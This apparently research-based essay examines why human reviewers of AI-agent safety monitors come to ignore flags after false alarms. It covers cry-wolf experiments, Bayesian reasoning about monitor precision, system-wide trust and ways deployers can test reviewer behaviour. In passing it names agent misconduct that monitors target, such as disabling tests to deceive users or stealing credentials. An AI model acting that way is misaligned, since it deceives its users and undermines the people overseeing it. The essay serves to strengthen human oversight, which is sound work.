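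A heavy workload can also make ignoring a source the right choice for both the reviewer and the company. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 160 flags a week and receives more than that from each of two monitors. The first monitor has a precision of 5% and the second 0.9%, and the problems they find are equally serious. If each problem would cost the company $100,000, checking a flag from the first monitor is worth $5,000 on average, and checking one from the second is worth about $900. She should spend the whole week on the first monitor and leave the second one's flags unread. Her manager should still hire more reviewers, because the unread flags are worth many times the cost of checking them.

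A deployer should therefore test how reviewers respond to flags at the busiest workload they are likely to face. Reviewers who open every flag in a quiet trial week may not do so after an incident has filled the queue.

### Whether false alarms damage more than compliance

False alarms might also change what people do when no alarm sounds, although in Meyer's model they should not. False alarms should lower only compliance, and misses only reliance, because an operator should judge alarms by how often they are true and silence by how often nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. In the million-session example, a sensible reviewer would doubt each flag but be almost certain that any given unflagged session was harmless, because only one of the 998,991 unflagged sessions contains a problem.

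Dixon and colleagues tested this separation with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. One group had no aid. The other groups each had an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms, or prone to misses. In 80 trials, the aid prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, for a precision of 56%. The aid prone to misses caught only 8 failures and raised no false alarms.

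Misses had no visible effect on compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as quickly as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm. They still responded to 93% of true alarms, and Dixon and colleagues think the delay came from double-checking the gauge. This group was also worse at telling failures from safe readings than the group with no aid.

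Students' performance when no alarm sounded conflicts with Meyer's model. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet they followed the target less accurately than the group with the perfect aid, even on trials without an alarm. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had damaged reliance as well as compliance.

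Another possible explanation, which they also raise, is that students may have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster. That would have been sensible, because this aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. If so, their attention to the gauge reflects how often they expected an alarm more than whether they trusted the silence.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler avoided this difficulty in a later experiment, reported in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. They asked 60 students to search blurred images for the digit 3. Before each image, a red or green light indicated whether the digit was likely to be there, and after each image the students learned whether they had been right. For some students, the researchers varied how often the red light was correct while keeping the green light 90% correct. They did the reverse for other students.

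Making the green light less accurate did not change how students responded to the red light. But students showed no measurable reliance on the green light when the red light's precision was 0.75, and did rely on it when the red light's precision was 0.95, although the green light was equally accurate in both cases. This supports the finding by Dixon and colleagues, in a study without the frequent interruptions that theirs had.

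Other experiments suggest the opposite. In the chemical-plant study, students in the three groups with the lowest precision let almost every green-lit container pass, even when 90% of red lights were false. Manzey and colleagues see this as support for Meyer's model, but note that they did not design the experiment to test it. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a steering task and an alarm for possible collisions. One group had equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another had four times as many false alarms as misses. The extra false alarms slowed responses by about a second in some conditions, but the second group steered better and detected collisions more accurately, probably in part because its alarm missed fewer of them.

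Wickens and Colcombe therefore favour a fairly loose threshold. But their alarm had a precision of 0.70, and they warn that the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger in systems with a precision well below 0.50. The precision of AI safety monitors may be far below 0.50, so the study only weakly supports loosening their thresholds.

Researchers also disagree about why false alarms might do more damage than misses. One explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice. Wiczorek and colleagues doubt the simplest version of this, because the students in their study received the same feedback after both kinds of error. They suggest that people may fear causing a miss, and so stop relying on a system when it gives no alarm once it has made any kind of error. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, used a simulated baggage-screening task to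 test whether people prefer an aid whose bias towards false alarms or misses matches their own, and found no such tendency.

The difference may also depend on the task. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most earlier studies used difficult detection tasks. An experiment from 2006 found that both kinds of error damaged trust about equally when they were easy to see. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), an experiment in which 68 people monitored drones, still treats it as unclear whether the difference comes from how noticeable the errors are or from trust.

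For reviewers of AI agents, the effect on compliance, meaning how quickly and how often they respond to flags, is the safer prediction. In experiments by Dixon and colleagues and by Wiczorek and colleagues, misses did not change compliance, and reviewers rarely see a monitor's misses. A deployer should therefore expect false flags to cause most of any drop in compliance.

The effect on reliance is harder to apply to transcript monitoring. A student could glance at a gauge while the alarm was silent, but nobody can read 998,991 unflagged transcripts. A team that loses faith in its monitor might still read random transcripts instead of the flagged ones. In the million-session example, checking a random unflagged session would avert about ten cents of losses on average, compared with about $890 for a flagged one. Random checks can help a deployer estimate what the monitor misses, but they are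 a very poor substitute for reading its flags to find problems.

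## How a bad record turns into dismissal on sight

Before the test began, the students in the chemical-plant experiment knew roughly how often their alarm was right. A reviewer of AI agents usually has to work this out from the flags she opens. Each false flag makes her think the next one is less likely to be right. Once she thinks flags are too unlikely to be right to be worth opening, she stops seeing the evidence that could change her mind.

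### What one false alarm does to the next

Breznitz studied the simplest form of this process, a single false alarm followed by another warning. In the experiments reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984), he told people that they would receive an intense electric shock at a set time. They couldn't avoid the shock, had not felt it before, and watched a clock as the time approached. Breznitz then called off the shock and later threatened them again. He measured how much each threat frightened them by their heart rate and the electrical conductivity of their skin, which rises with sweating.

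Cancelling the threat weakened people's reaction to the next one. The effect was stronger when the two threats were similar and when the cancelled shock had seemed more likely. Explaining the cancellation afterwards did not restore the threat's credibility.

These results don't prove that people had formed a judgement about the source. They may have just got used to being threatened, since habituation also carries over most strongly to similar signals. The effect of probability fits a judgement better, because a source that was wrong when nearly certain deserves to lose more credibility than one that was wrong when hesitant. But a more probable shock also frightened people more initially, so their fear could drop further. A later laboratory game about forecasts of danger gives some support to the judgement explanation, because flat recommendations to take precautions were more vulnerable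 to the cry-wolf effect than forecasts that included a probability.

In some of the experiments, people could also protect themselves. They received three warnings and had three minutes to act. According to Breznitz, most who acted did so as soon as the first warning began, so few can have changed their minds when the second and third arrived. A reviewer who decides from the sender's name whether to open a flag is also deciding at the first signal. But unlike the participants, she isn't afraid of an electric shock and can read the transcript. The experiments are better evidence that one false alarm can weaken the next warning than of how much it will weaken a monitor's next flag.

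### From a run of false flags to an opinion of the monitor

Ten false flags in a row could come from a useless monitor or from a useful one that has been unlucky. A reviewer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to work out how likely each explanation is.

Suppose one in five flags from a useful monitor is true, and one in a hundred from a useless one. The reviewer starts out 90% confident that her monitor is useful, which is odds of 9 to 1. A useful monitor's flags are false 80% of the time and a useless one's 99% of the time, so each false flag multiplies her odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81. Each true flag multiplies them by 0.20 ÷ 0.01, or 20.

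| False flags opened, with no true ones | Confidence that the monitor is useful | Chance that the next flag is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 18% |
| 5 | 76% | 15% |
| 10 | 52% | 11% |
| 20 | 11% | 3% |
| 30 | 1.5% | 1.3% |

When the next flag arrives, the relevant column is the last one. The new flag may have the same text as the first, but the reviewer now has good reason to believe it less. This is source discounting, and she has made no mistake so far.

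Her opinion would also recover quickly. One true flag outweighs about fourteen false ones, so a true eleventh flag would raise her confidence from 52% to 96%. A reviewer who reasoned this way and kept opening flags would not stay wrong about a useful monitor for long.

A reviewer may lose confidence in a monitor before she has checked any of its flags. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled a listener who does not know whether a source is reliable. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one reports at random. A reliable monitor would therefore flag every bad session and nothing else, while an unreliable one would flag, say, 10% of all sessions whatever they contain. If 1% of sessions are bad and the reviewer is 90% confident that the monitor is reliable, a single flag should cut her confidence to 47%, because an unreliable monitor flags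 ten times as many sessions as a reliable one. She should also put the chance that the flagged session is bad at about 48%. If she had started out only 50% confident in the monitor, that chance would be 10%, and at 10% confidence it would be 2%, compared with a base rate of 1%.

Experiments by the psychologist Ulrike Hahn and colleagues indicate that people trust a source less after it makes an improbable claim. This is often reasonable, but Hahn and colleagues have also warned that it misleads listeners whose starting opinion is wrong, because they then lose trust in accurate sources for contradicting them. A reviewer who is sure that her company's agents would never sabotage anything will treat a flag for sabotage as a fault in the monitor. The monitor therefore loses the most credibility over its most surprising flags, which may include the most important ones.

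### Why an unlucky start is never corrected

People learn an alarm's precision fairly well if they find out whether each alarm was true. After practising, the students Wiczorek and Manzey tested made no reliable error on average when the true precision was 0.3 or 0.5. They somewhat underestimated the most precise alarms and overestimated the least precise one. But during practice a buzzer also sounded when they ignored a true alarm, so those who ignored alarms learned as much as those who responded. A reviewer who closes a flag without reading it gets no such feedback.

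People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, so they learn nothing more about the things they avoid. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the result the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. This ordinary kind of learning can produce the apparent aversion to risk and change in people and organisations that is usually put down to temperament or culture. As Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, people who learn this way correct their overestimates but not their underestimates.

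Suppose that one in five of a monitor's flags is true, and that each reviewer gives up on the monitor if her first ten flags are all false. About 11% of reviewers (0.8 to the tenth power) will then abandon a useful monitor because of bad luck. About 12% will be lucky and find at least four true flags in their first ten, when the average is two. They will think too well of the monitor, but they will keep opening its flags, and the results will soon correct their opinion. The unlucky reviewers have stopped opening flags, so their opinion stays too low. The average opinion of the monitor therefore ends up too low, even though nobody was prejudiced against it.

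The rule is harsher still if a reviewer applies it throughout her time in the job, giving up after any ten false flags in a row. On average, she will give up after about 42 flags. Lower precision also makes an unlucky start far more likely, as the next table shows. Its last column gives the number of flags she would have to open, all of them false, before giving up, to keep the chance of abandoning a monitor with that precision to at most 5%.

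| Precision | Chance that the first ten flags are all false | False flags to open before giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 0.9% | 91% | 332 |

Nearly every reviewer who used the ten-flag rule would give up on a monitor with 0.9% precision, the figure in the million-session example. Checking 332 flags at fifteen minutes each would take one reviewer 83 hours, so few are likely to test such a monitor fairly on their own.

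Denrell proves that the bias remains even when people sample a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it, and that most learners who follow Bayes' rule also end up underestimating the option. If one flag in five is true, a reviewer who checks ten a day will find about two true flags a day. If she cuts back to one a week, she will wait five weeks on average for the next true flag.

People's habit of relying on small samples can look like the hot stove effect from outside, but Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* distinguishes the two. If only 5% of a monitor's flags are true, a reviewer who judges it by its last ten flags will see no true ones 60% of the time, even if she opens everything. Making her open more flags would correct the hot stove effect, but she would also need to see the monitor's longer record to stop judging it by ten flags.

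### When true flags count as false ones

So far the reviewer has recognised a true flag whenever she opened one. In a 2010 account of selling Coverity, a commercial tool that scans source code for bugs, its developers describe customers who often failed to recognise correct reports, even of serious errors. One programmer wrongly insisted, after a heated argument, that the C language allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. When programmers didn't understand a report, they tended to call it a false positive and look no further.

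The developers say that people began to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false. As people trusted it less, they were quicker to label a complicated report false, and each such label lowered their trust further. True reports that were hard to follow could also start this cycle. The company responded by aiming for fewer than 20% false reports from its established checks. It dropped some kinds of analysis because their results were too difficult to explain, and for years it did not report concurrency errors (faults that arise when parts of a program run at the same time), although it could find them fairly easily.

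This is a vendor's recollection of its customers, and the 30% figure is an untested rule of thumb. The sellers also had a motive to blame confused customers for rejected reports. But Linux kernel developers behaved similarly. They investigated fewer reports of the kinds that were hard to diagnose, and one said he had skipped some because they looked too hard and others because they looked like false positives.

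The circle could be worse for a monitor of AI agents. A knowledgeable colleague can settle whether a program writes past the end of an array, but a reviewer may spend an hour with a transcript and still not know whether an agent disabled a test by mistake or to deceive its user. If she already doubts the monitor, she will probably decide that it was a mistake. If she labels half of the true flags false, a monitor with 20% precision appears to have 10%, and the chance that her first ten flags all look false rises from 11% to 35%. A deployer who calculates precision from reviewers' verdicts will also get 10%, and may conclude that the reviewers were right to be sceptical.

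The share of flags that are false can also grow while the monitor stays the same. *False positives over time* (Chou, 2005) points out that programmers fix the real defects a tool finds and leave the harmless code that set off the false reports. Suppose a first scan produces 80 true reports and 20 false ones, and the programmers fix the 80 defects. The next scan produces ten new reports, eight of them true, and repeats the 20 old false ones, so only 8 of the 30 reports are true. Agent transcripts are separate events, so old flags don't return in quite the same way. But if a company retrains an agent to stop disabling tests, and the agent goes on deleting its own temporary files, the monitor will keep falsely flagging the deletions after the true flags have gone.

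### Early mistakes, obvious mistakes and mistakes by machines

Coverity's developers thought that the first few reports mattered far more than later ones, and suggested that three false reports at the start might be enough to turn people against the tool. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the flags matters only if the reviewer may stop before opening them all. If reviewers gave up whenever the first three flags were false, 51% would abandon a monitor that is right one time in five, but fewer than 1% would abandon a tool that met Coverity's target of 80% true reports. Early errors can therefore do lasting damage even if people give no extra weight to first impressions.

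Some false flags also do more damage than others. According to Coverity's developers, users who saw a stupid false report concluded that the tool itself was stupid. This is partly reasonable. If a useful monitor makes a certain silly mistake in 1% of its flags and a useless one makes it in 20%, seeing that mistake once divides the odds that the monitor is useful by 20. About fourteen ordinary false flags would do as much harm. The inference assumes that silly mistakes are a sign of general incompetence, as they often are in people. It is riskier with language models, which can fail on an easy case and succeed on a hard one. A monitor that flags an agent for deleting its own temporary file may still be good at spotting stolen credentials.

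People may also forgive a machine less readily than a person. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, and paid them based on accuracy. One task was to predict business students' performance from their applications. People who had seen the model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion".

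Later work narrowed the claim. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants mostly had no feedback on the advice, while those of Dietvorst and colleagues had seen the model err, so the two results are compatible. People may start out trusting an algorithm and then lose that trust quickly. Consistent with this, Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol found in an experiment that after bad advice, people cut their use of a computer's advice more than their use of a person's.

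This suggests that people will start with some goodwill toward a new monitor, and that it will fall steeply after the first visible errors. But the participants in these studies judged numerical forecasts, which are nearly always a little wrong, and they usually had a human alternative. A reviewer of AI agents has no human colleague who could read a million transcripts in the monitor's place. She might be harder on the monitor than on a person with the same record, but these studies don't show how much harder.

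### Opinions passed between colleagues

A reviewer can also adopt a colleague's opinion of a monitor. In a team of ten whose monitor is right one time in five, there is a 68% chance that at least one member's first ten flags are all false. If that person tells the other nine not to bother, they may give up on a monitor that has worked well enough for them, or that they have never tried. A newcomer who hears the same opinion from three colleagues will probably count it as three pieces of evidence, although all three may be repeating what one person concluded from a run of false flags.

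Colleagues can also make it embarrassing to take a warning seriously. When bird flu proved less serious than the first warnings had suggested, some New Zealanders who had heeded them were ridiculed by people they knew. Coverity's developers worried about similar ridicule inside the companies they sold to. An expensive tool needed a senior employee to champion it, and that person usually had at least one enemy who could use a laughable false report against them.

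Good opinions spread the same way. One company laid off 110 people a week after agreeing to buy Coverity, and some of them suggested the tool to their next employers, which led to four more sales. The developers also learned to present results to large meetings, where it was more likely that someone would understand a difficult report and could explain to a doubtful colleague why it was true.

If the ten reviewers shared their results instead of their verdicts, each could judge by a hundred flags after checking only ten herself. The chance that all hundred were false would be less than one in a billion. The unlucky reviewer would see that her colleagues had found about twenty real problems, which would give her a reason to open the eleventh flag.

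## Finding out what reviewers count as one source

Reviewers who share their results learn about a monitor faster, but only if they know which monitor each flag came from. A deployer may run several monitors, or one monitor that looks for several kinds of problem, and send all the flags to one inbox under one name. Reviewers may then judge every flag by the inbox's overall record and stop opening good flags because of bad ones.

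Suppose the monitor in the million-session example shares an inbox with a second monitor that looks only for stolen credentials. The first raises 1,009 flags, of which 9 are true. The second raises 50, of which 20 are true, a precision of 40%. The inbox as a whole has 29 true flags out of 1,059, a precision of 2.7%. A reviewer who treats the inbox as one source and ignores sources with a precision below 5% will miss the second monitor's flags, which include more than two thirds of the true ones. She could easily form a low opinion of the inbox early on, because there is a 76% chance that its first ten flags are all false, compared with 0.6% for the second monitor's first ten.

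When people judge several separate aids by one shared level of trust, one bad aid lowers their trust in the good ones. Psychologists call this system-wide trust. The opposite is component-specific trust, in which people judge each aid by its own record. Many people fall in between, losing a lot of trust in the aid that failed and a little in the others.

### Experiments with several aids

The first experiments suggested that people judge each component of a system separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews two studies from the early 1990s in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. One subsystem sometimes failed and the other two worked perfectly. People's trust in one subsystem could change without changing their trust in the others.

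Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found the opposite. Their 36 participants followed a moving target, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was right more often than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of how reliable the whole system was, rather than judge each aid separately.

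With only two aids, the worse one makes up half the system, so its effect on people's view of the whole may be unsurprising. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, point out this limitation and describe a follow-up with four gauges, three of which had perfect aids. Distrust still spread, even though the fourth aid made misses instead of false alarms and participants had no second task to distract them. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust.

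*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) increased the number of gauges to eight. Seven aids were perfect and the eighth was right 70% of the time. Its errors were either all false alarms or all misses. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect. False alarms affected both compliance and reliance, as in the single-gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

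If people simply averaged the aids' accuracy, adding good aids would soon dilute the effect of a bad one. If the others are always right, one aid that is right 70% of the time lowers the average to 85% in a group of two, but only to about 96% in a group of eight. A deployer shouldn't count on this dilution, because a noisy monitor sends more flags than a precise one. In the shared inbox, the first of the two monitors sends 95% of the flags.

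Other researchers have since found that distrust also spreads in simulated drone missions, so the effect isn't limited to one laboratory or to gauges. Lopez and colleagues conclude from this work that system-wide trust can slow people's responses, worsen their performance and make them check reliable aids more than they need to.

### Why reviewers might keep monitors apart

Most of these experiments used students with little experience of the system, and the gauge experiments gave them several near-identical aids that did the same job. According to Lopez and colleagues, only three studies in this literature ran over several days, and they are among the few that found component-specific trust. A reviewer who works with the same monitors for months may therefore learn to tell them apart. But those three studies also differed from the rest in other ways, and nobody has tested whether experience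 itself leads to component-specific trust.

Pressure is another possible explanation. Lopez and colleagues note that studies finding system-wide trust often gave people a time limit, a difficult main task or a second task. Keeping a separate record for each aid takes effort, and busy people may not bother. If so, reviewers with long queues are more likely to lump monitors together, however experienced they are. *Trust in systems*, a critical review by Atchley, Barr and colleagues (2024), describes the literature, including work on how trust spreads between components, as inconsistent and lists 17 questions that researchers still need to answer.

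The reliability figures also don't translate directly to AI monitors. A "70% reliable" aid is wrong in 30% of all cases. The first monitor in the shared inbox classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly, so it would count as an excellent aid in these experiments. But more than 99% of its flags are false, so a reviewer sees almost nothing but its mistakes. The experiments show that distrust can spread between aids, but not how far it would spread from a monitor like this.

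### Separate voices in a simulated smart home

Lopez and colleagues tried to help people tell components apart by giving each one a name and a voice. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant for each room. The automation made no errors in the first 12 rounds. In the next 48, it set the living room lights correctly only 60% of the time and still made no errors in the other rooms. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each block.

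| | One voice, first block | One voice, second block | Four voices, first block | Four voices, second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Other three rooms (average) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, students lost trust only in the living room. The small drop for the other rooms was not statistically significant. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose by almost 20 points. The difference in pattern between the two groups had a partial eta squared of 0.17, meaning it explained about 17% of the variation in trust ratings that the other factors in the design did not explain.

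Lopez and colleagues interpret the one-voice result as a sign of system-wide trust, because a fault in one room changed trust in the others. But system-wide trust, as they define it, should have lowered trust in the good rooms. The students may instead have appreciated the working rooms more once they had a bad one for comparison. An earlier study found a similar contrast. Lopez and colleagues also consider whether students were just raising their trust to match how reliable the automation was, since they had rated perfect automation at only about 46. That wouldn't explain why the four-voice group didn't do the same.

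The experiment suggests that people judge components more independently when each has its own identity. It doesn't show that separate voices stop distrust from spreading, because no distrust spread in the group with one voice. Judging components more independently also might not change how people use them. Both groups used the living-room automation less after it became unreliable, and the number of voices had no reliable effect on how often students used any of the automation.

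Students also learned from the assistant at once which room it had got wrong. A reviewer may spend fifteen minutes finding out that a flag is false, and by then she may not remember which monitor sent it. The students were under no time pressure and lost nothing when the lights were wrong.

Other attempts to get people to judge components separately have had less success. In one drone experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, half the participants worked with four similar-looking drones and half with drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Both groups showed system-wide trust. Participants in the second group probably noticed that the drones looked different but still thought of them all as drones. In another experiment, feedback on each component's performance helped people tell the components apart, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

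### When one monitor's failure says something about another

Distrust of one device can spread to others, sometimes for good reason. In two online surveys of 94 and 120 Americans, Rice and colleagues asked some participants to imagine a trip on which a device failed, and the others to imagine the same trip without the failure. In the first survey, the oxygen masks on a flight dropped by mistake, and in the second, a rental car had a faulty low-fuel light. Participants who imagined the failure reported less trust in the failed device and in unrelated ones, such as the autopilot or the brakes. The partial eta squared for the failure was 0.37 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second. These figures include the drop in trust in the failed device, so they overstate how much distrust spread.

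Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, used the oxygen-mask story with 392 people in the United States and India. Participants also lost trust in the pilots, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. Emotion partly explained the loss of trust.

Surveys like these are weaker evidence than the gauge experiments because they record what people say about an imaginary trip, and Rice and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently in reality. The passengers' reaction may also be sensible. They knew nothing about the autopilot except that it belonged to an airline whose oxygen masks had just failed, which could be a sign of poor maintenance. People in the gauge experiments, however, could see that the other aids were working.

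A reviewer can also learn something about one monitor from another, especially if both use the same underlying model or the same instructions. Suppose she is 90% confident that each of two new monitors is useful, and that a run of twenty false flags from the first cuts her confidence in it to 11%, as in the earlier Bayesian example. She hasn't opened any flags from the second. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the monitors are either both useful or both not, and a 50% chance that they are unrelated, her confidence in the second should fall to about 51% (half of 11% plus half of 90%). If she thinks the chance of a link is only 10%, it should fall to about 82%.

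Some loss of trust in the second monitor is therefore justified, but the reviewer should soon stop relying on the first monitor's record and judge the second by its own, once she has opened enough of its flags. System-wide trust becomes a mistake when she keeps using the first monitor's record after that, or uses it as a reason never to open the second monitor's flags.

### From one algorithm to all of them

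Reviewers can hold one monitor's failure against another even when the two report to different inboxes or come from different companies. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants on how people generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms. In the first study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes.

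The average rating was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. Two further studies, one with a nationally representative sample and one with people who worked or had trained in technology, found similar gaps. All three were about a third of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small to medium. Technical knowledge didn't seem to reduce the gap, and in a later study, scores on an AI knowledge test made no difference.

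These first three studies did not include people who had read about no failure, so participants might have expected less of algorithms from the start rather than generalising from the story. To address this, Longoni and colleagues told everyone in later studies that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong on average, and the gap remained. They also found that people thought algorithms were more alike than human employees were, and that this belief statistically accounted for the gap. When they told participants that the algorithms had little in common, the gap disappeared.

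This research measured the public's predictions about government services, not whether people acted on a warning. If the findings extend to reviewers, a reviewer who has had a bad experience with one AI monitor may expect less of the next one, even if a different company built it. The government algorithms were unlikely to have much in common, as Longoni and colleagues note, but two monitors at one company may well run on the same model. A deployer who tells reviewers that the monitors are different should make sure this is true.

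Some of the reviewing is now done by AI models, which may generalise in a similar way. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studied a game in which AI agents could check one another's work. After one component failed and recovered, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models tended to check other components more often, including ones that had never failed. Failures close together had a much more lasting effect than the same number spread out. Checking more is different from dismissing flags, and it might even be useful in a model that filters a monitor's flags before they reach human reviewers. But a single noisy monitor could make the filter spend more time and money on every monitor's flags.

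### When a warning looks like a routine message

People can also treat different messages as if they came from one source without forming any opinion of the sender. Habituation to one signal can carry over to a new one that looks similar. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* with 600 people online, who sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click to continue. Once, after either the first picture or the fifteenth, a simulated browser security message or a picture of a yellow duck appeared instead. People who saw it after the fifteenth had already clicked through 14 notifications.

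Two of the four security messages looked much like the score notifications. One asked to share the user's location, and about 25% of people accepted it when it appeared first, compared with 46% after 14 notifications. Acceptance of the other, a request to install a browser extension, rose from about 25% to 39%, though the evidence for that rise is weaker. Acceptance did not increase significantly for the two messages that looked different, which were about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros. People responded to the duck, which was included to rule out tiredness, about as quickly late in the task as at the start.

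The four messages also asked about different things, so their appearance may not explain the whole difference. Only about 3% of people accepted the program download, whether it came early or late, perhaps because it seemed too risky or out of place. Reaction times were less clear-cut than choices, since people responded about half a second faster to the download message when it came late, even though it looked unlike the notifications. The researchers add that people may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

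A later paper of the same name, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It concludes that habituation to notifications can carry over to warnings even when people can consciously tell the two apart, and that the effect is weaker when the two look different or require different responses.

For a reviewer, the routine messages might be notices that an agent has finished a job or that a nightly report is ready. If a monitor's flags look like these notices, she could become habituated to them before the monitor has raised a false one. This is an inference from browser messages, which people dismiss in a second or two, whereas flags may sit in a queue for days. It applies best to the moment when a notification appears and she decides whether to open it.

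### Which shared features matter

These findings suggest that different features matter for attention and for trust. A distinctive appearance seems to help people notice a warning, but differences in appearance didn't stop distrust from spreading between the drones. If a deployer gives each monitor its own colour, reviewers may notice its flags but still think all the monitors are useless.

The smart-home experiment gives some support for using separate names, though the names came with separate voices and had no reliable effect on use. The effect of sharing a channel, such as an inbox, is less certain because none of these experiments compared one channel with several. Sharing one seems likely to matter when the channel is all a reviewer can see before deciding. For example, OpenAI sends developers only an identification number, so a warning about stolen data looks the same as one about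 a trivial misunderstanding until someone fetches the alert.

Reviewers can't see which model underlies a monitor, but they may guess it from the monitors' writing style or shared mistakes. If two monitors both flag agents for deleting their own temporary files, a reviewer has reason to suspect a common cause. A deployer can check this by comparing the explanations for each monitor's false flags. If the same few errors account for most of them, the monitors share a weakness, even if they have different names.

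### How to find out what reviewers group together

A deployer can begin by asking each reviewer separately how many systems send her flags. A reviewer who says one when there are four can't be keeping four separate records. The deployer can then ask how many of the next 100 flags from each monitor, or in each category, she expects to be true, and compare her answers with the logs. In the shared-inbox example, the correct answers are about 1 and 40. If she says 3 for both, she is probably treating them as one source. If she says 1 and 15, the first monitor may have lowered her opinion of the second, or she may have seen too few of the second monitor's flags to know.

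A reviewer's behaviour may not match her answers, as in the smart-home experiment, so the deployer should also examine which flags she opens. The deployer can compare how often reviewers open the precise monitor's flags just after a run of false flags from the noisy one with how often they open them at other times. Detecting a drop in this rate from 80% to 60% takes about 80 of the precise monitor's flags in each condition. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% takes about 290, and more if a few reviewers account for most of the flags.

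Such a drop could also occur because the noisy monitor's flags leave reviewers with no time. The deployer should therefore compare periods with similar workloads, including some in which true flags or other urgent work kept reviewers busy. If reviewers open fewer of the precise monitor's flags only after false flags, even when the queue is short, distrust is the better explanation.

An experiment can show which shared feature leads reviewers to treat different monitors as one source. For a few weeks, the deployer could give half the reviewers flags labelled with each monitor's own name and the other half the same flags under a shared name, keeping the inbox, layout and text identical. If the first group opens more of the precise monitor's flags, the shared name was part of the problem. The deployer can then test the layout or the channel in the same way. With only ten reviewers, a few unusually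 diligent people could decide the result, so each reviewer should ideally spend some weeks with each version, in random order. Reviewers may still remember how to tell the monitors apart after the names disappear, and this would make the effect look smaller than it is.

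## Judging whether the laboratory results hold at work

Most experiments on false alarms tested students, who had little to lose and often could not check whether an alarm was true. People who handle warnings at work usually have more at stake and more information, and studies of them have had mixed results. In one study, air traffic controllers showed no sign of neglecting true alerts, although nearly half of their alerts were false. In another, public health reviewers abandoned an alerting system.

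A high dismissal rate alone doesn't prove a cry-wolf effect. So the most useful field studies separate true warnings from false ones and look at how people responded to the true ones, but few studies do this.

### Air traffic control

Some people have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for aircraft collisions. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the effect in everyday traffic. They analysed aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts, each warning that two planes might come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

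Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. The same pattern would appear if controllers sensibly ignored only false alerts, because a centre where 58% of alerts were false would leave about twice as many unanswered as one where 28% were. Controllers also changed planes' courses before the alert came, so they were not relying on it to notice a conflict.

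Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert software needed no substantial change. Their result is reassuring about alerts of that quality, but even at a centre where 58% of alerts were false, 42% were true, far more than the 0.9% in the million-session example. The sample was also too small to rule out rare failures. About 270 of the alerts were true, so even if controllers had handled all of them properly, their long-run miss rate could still be about 1%.

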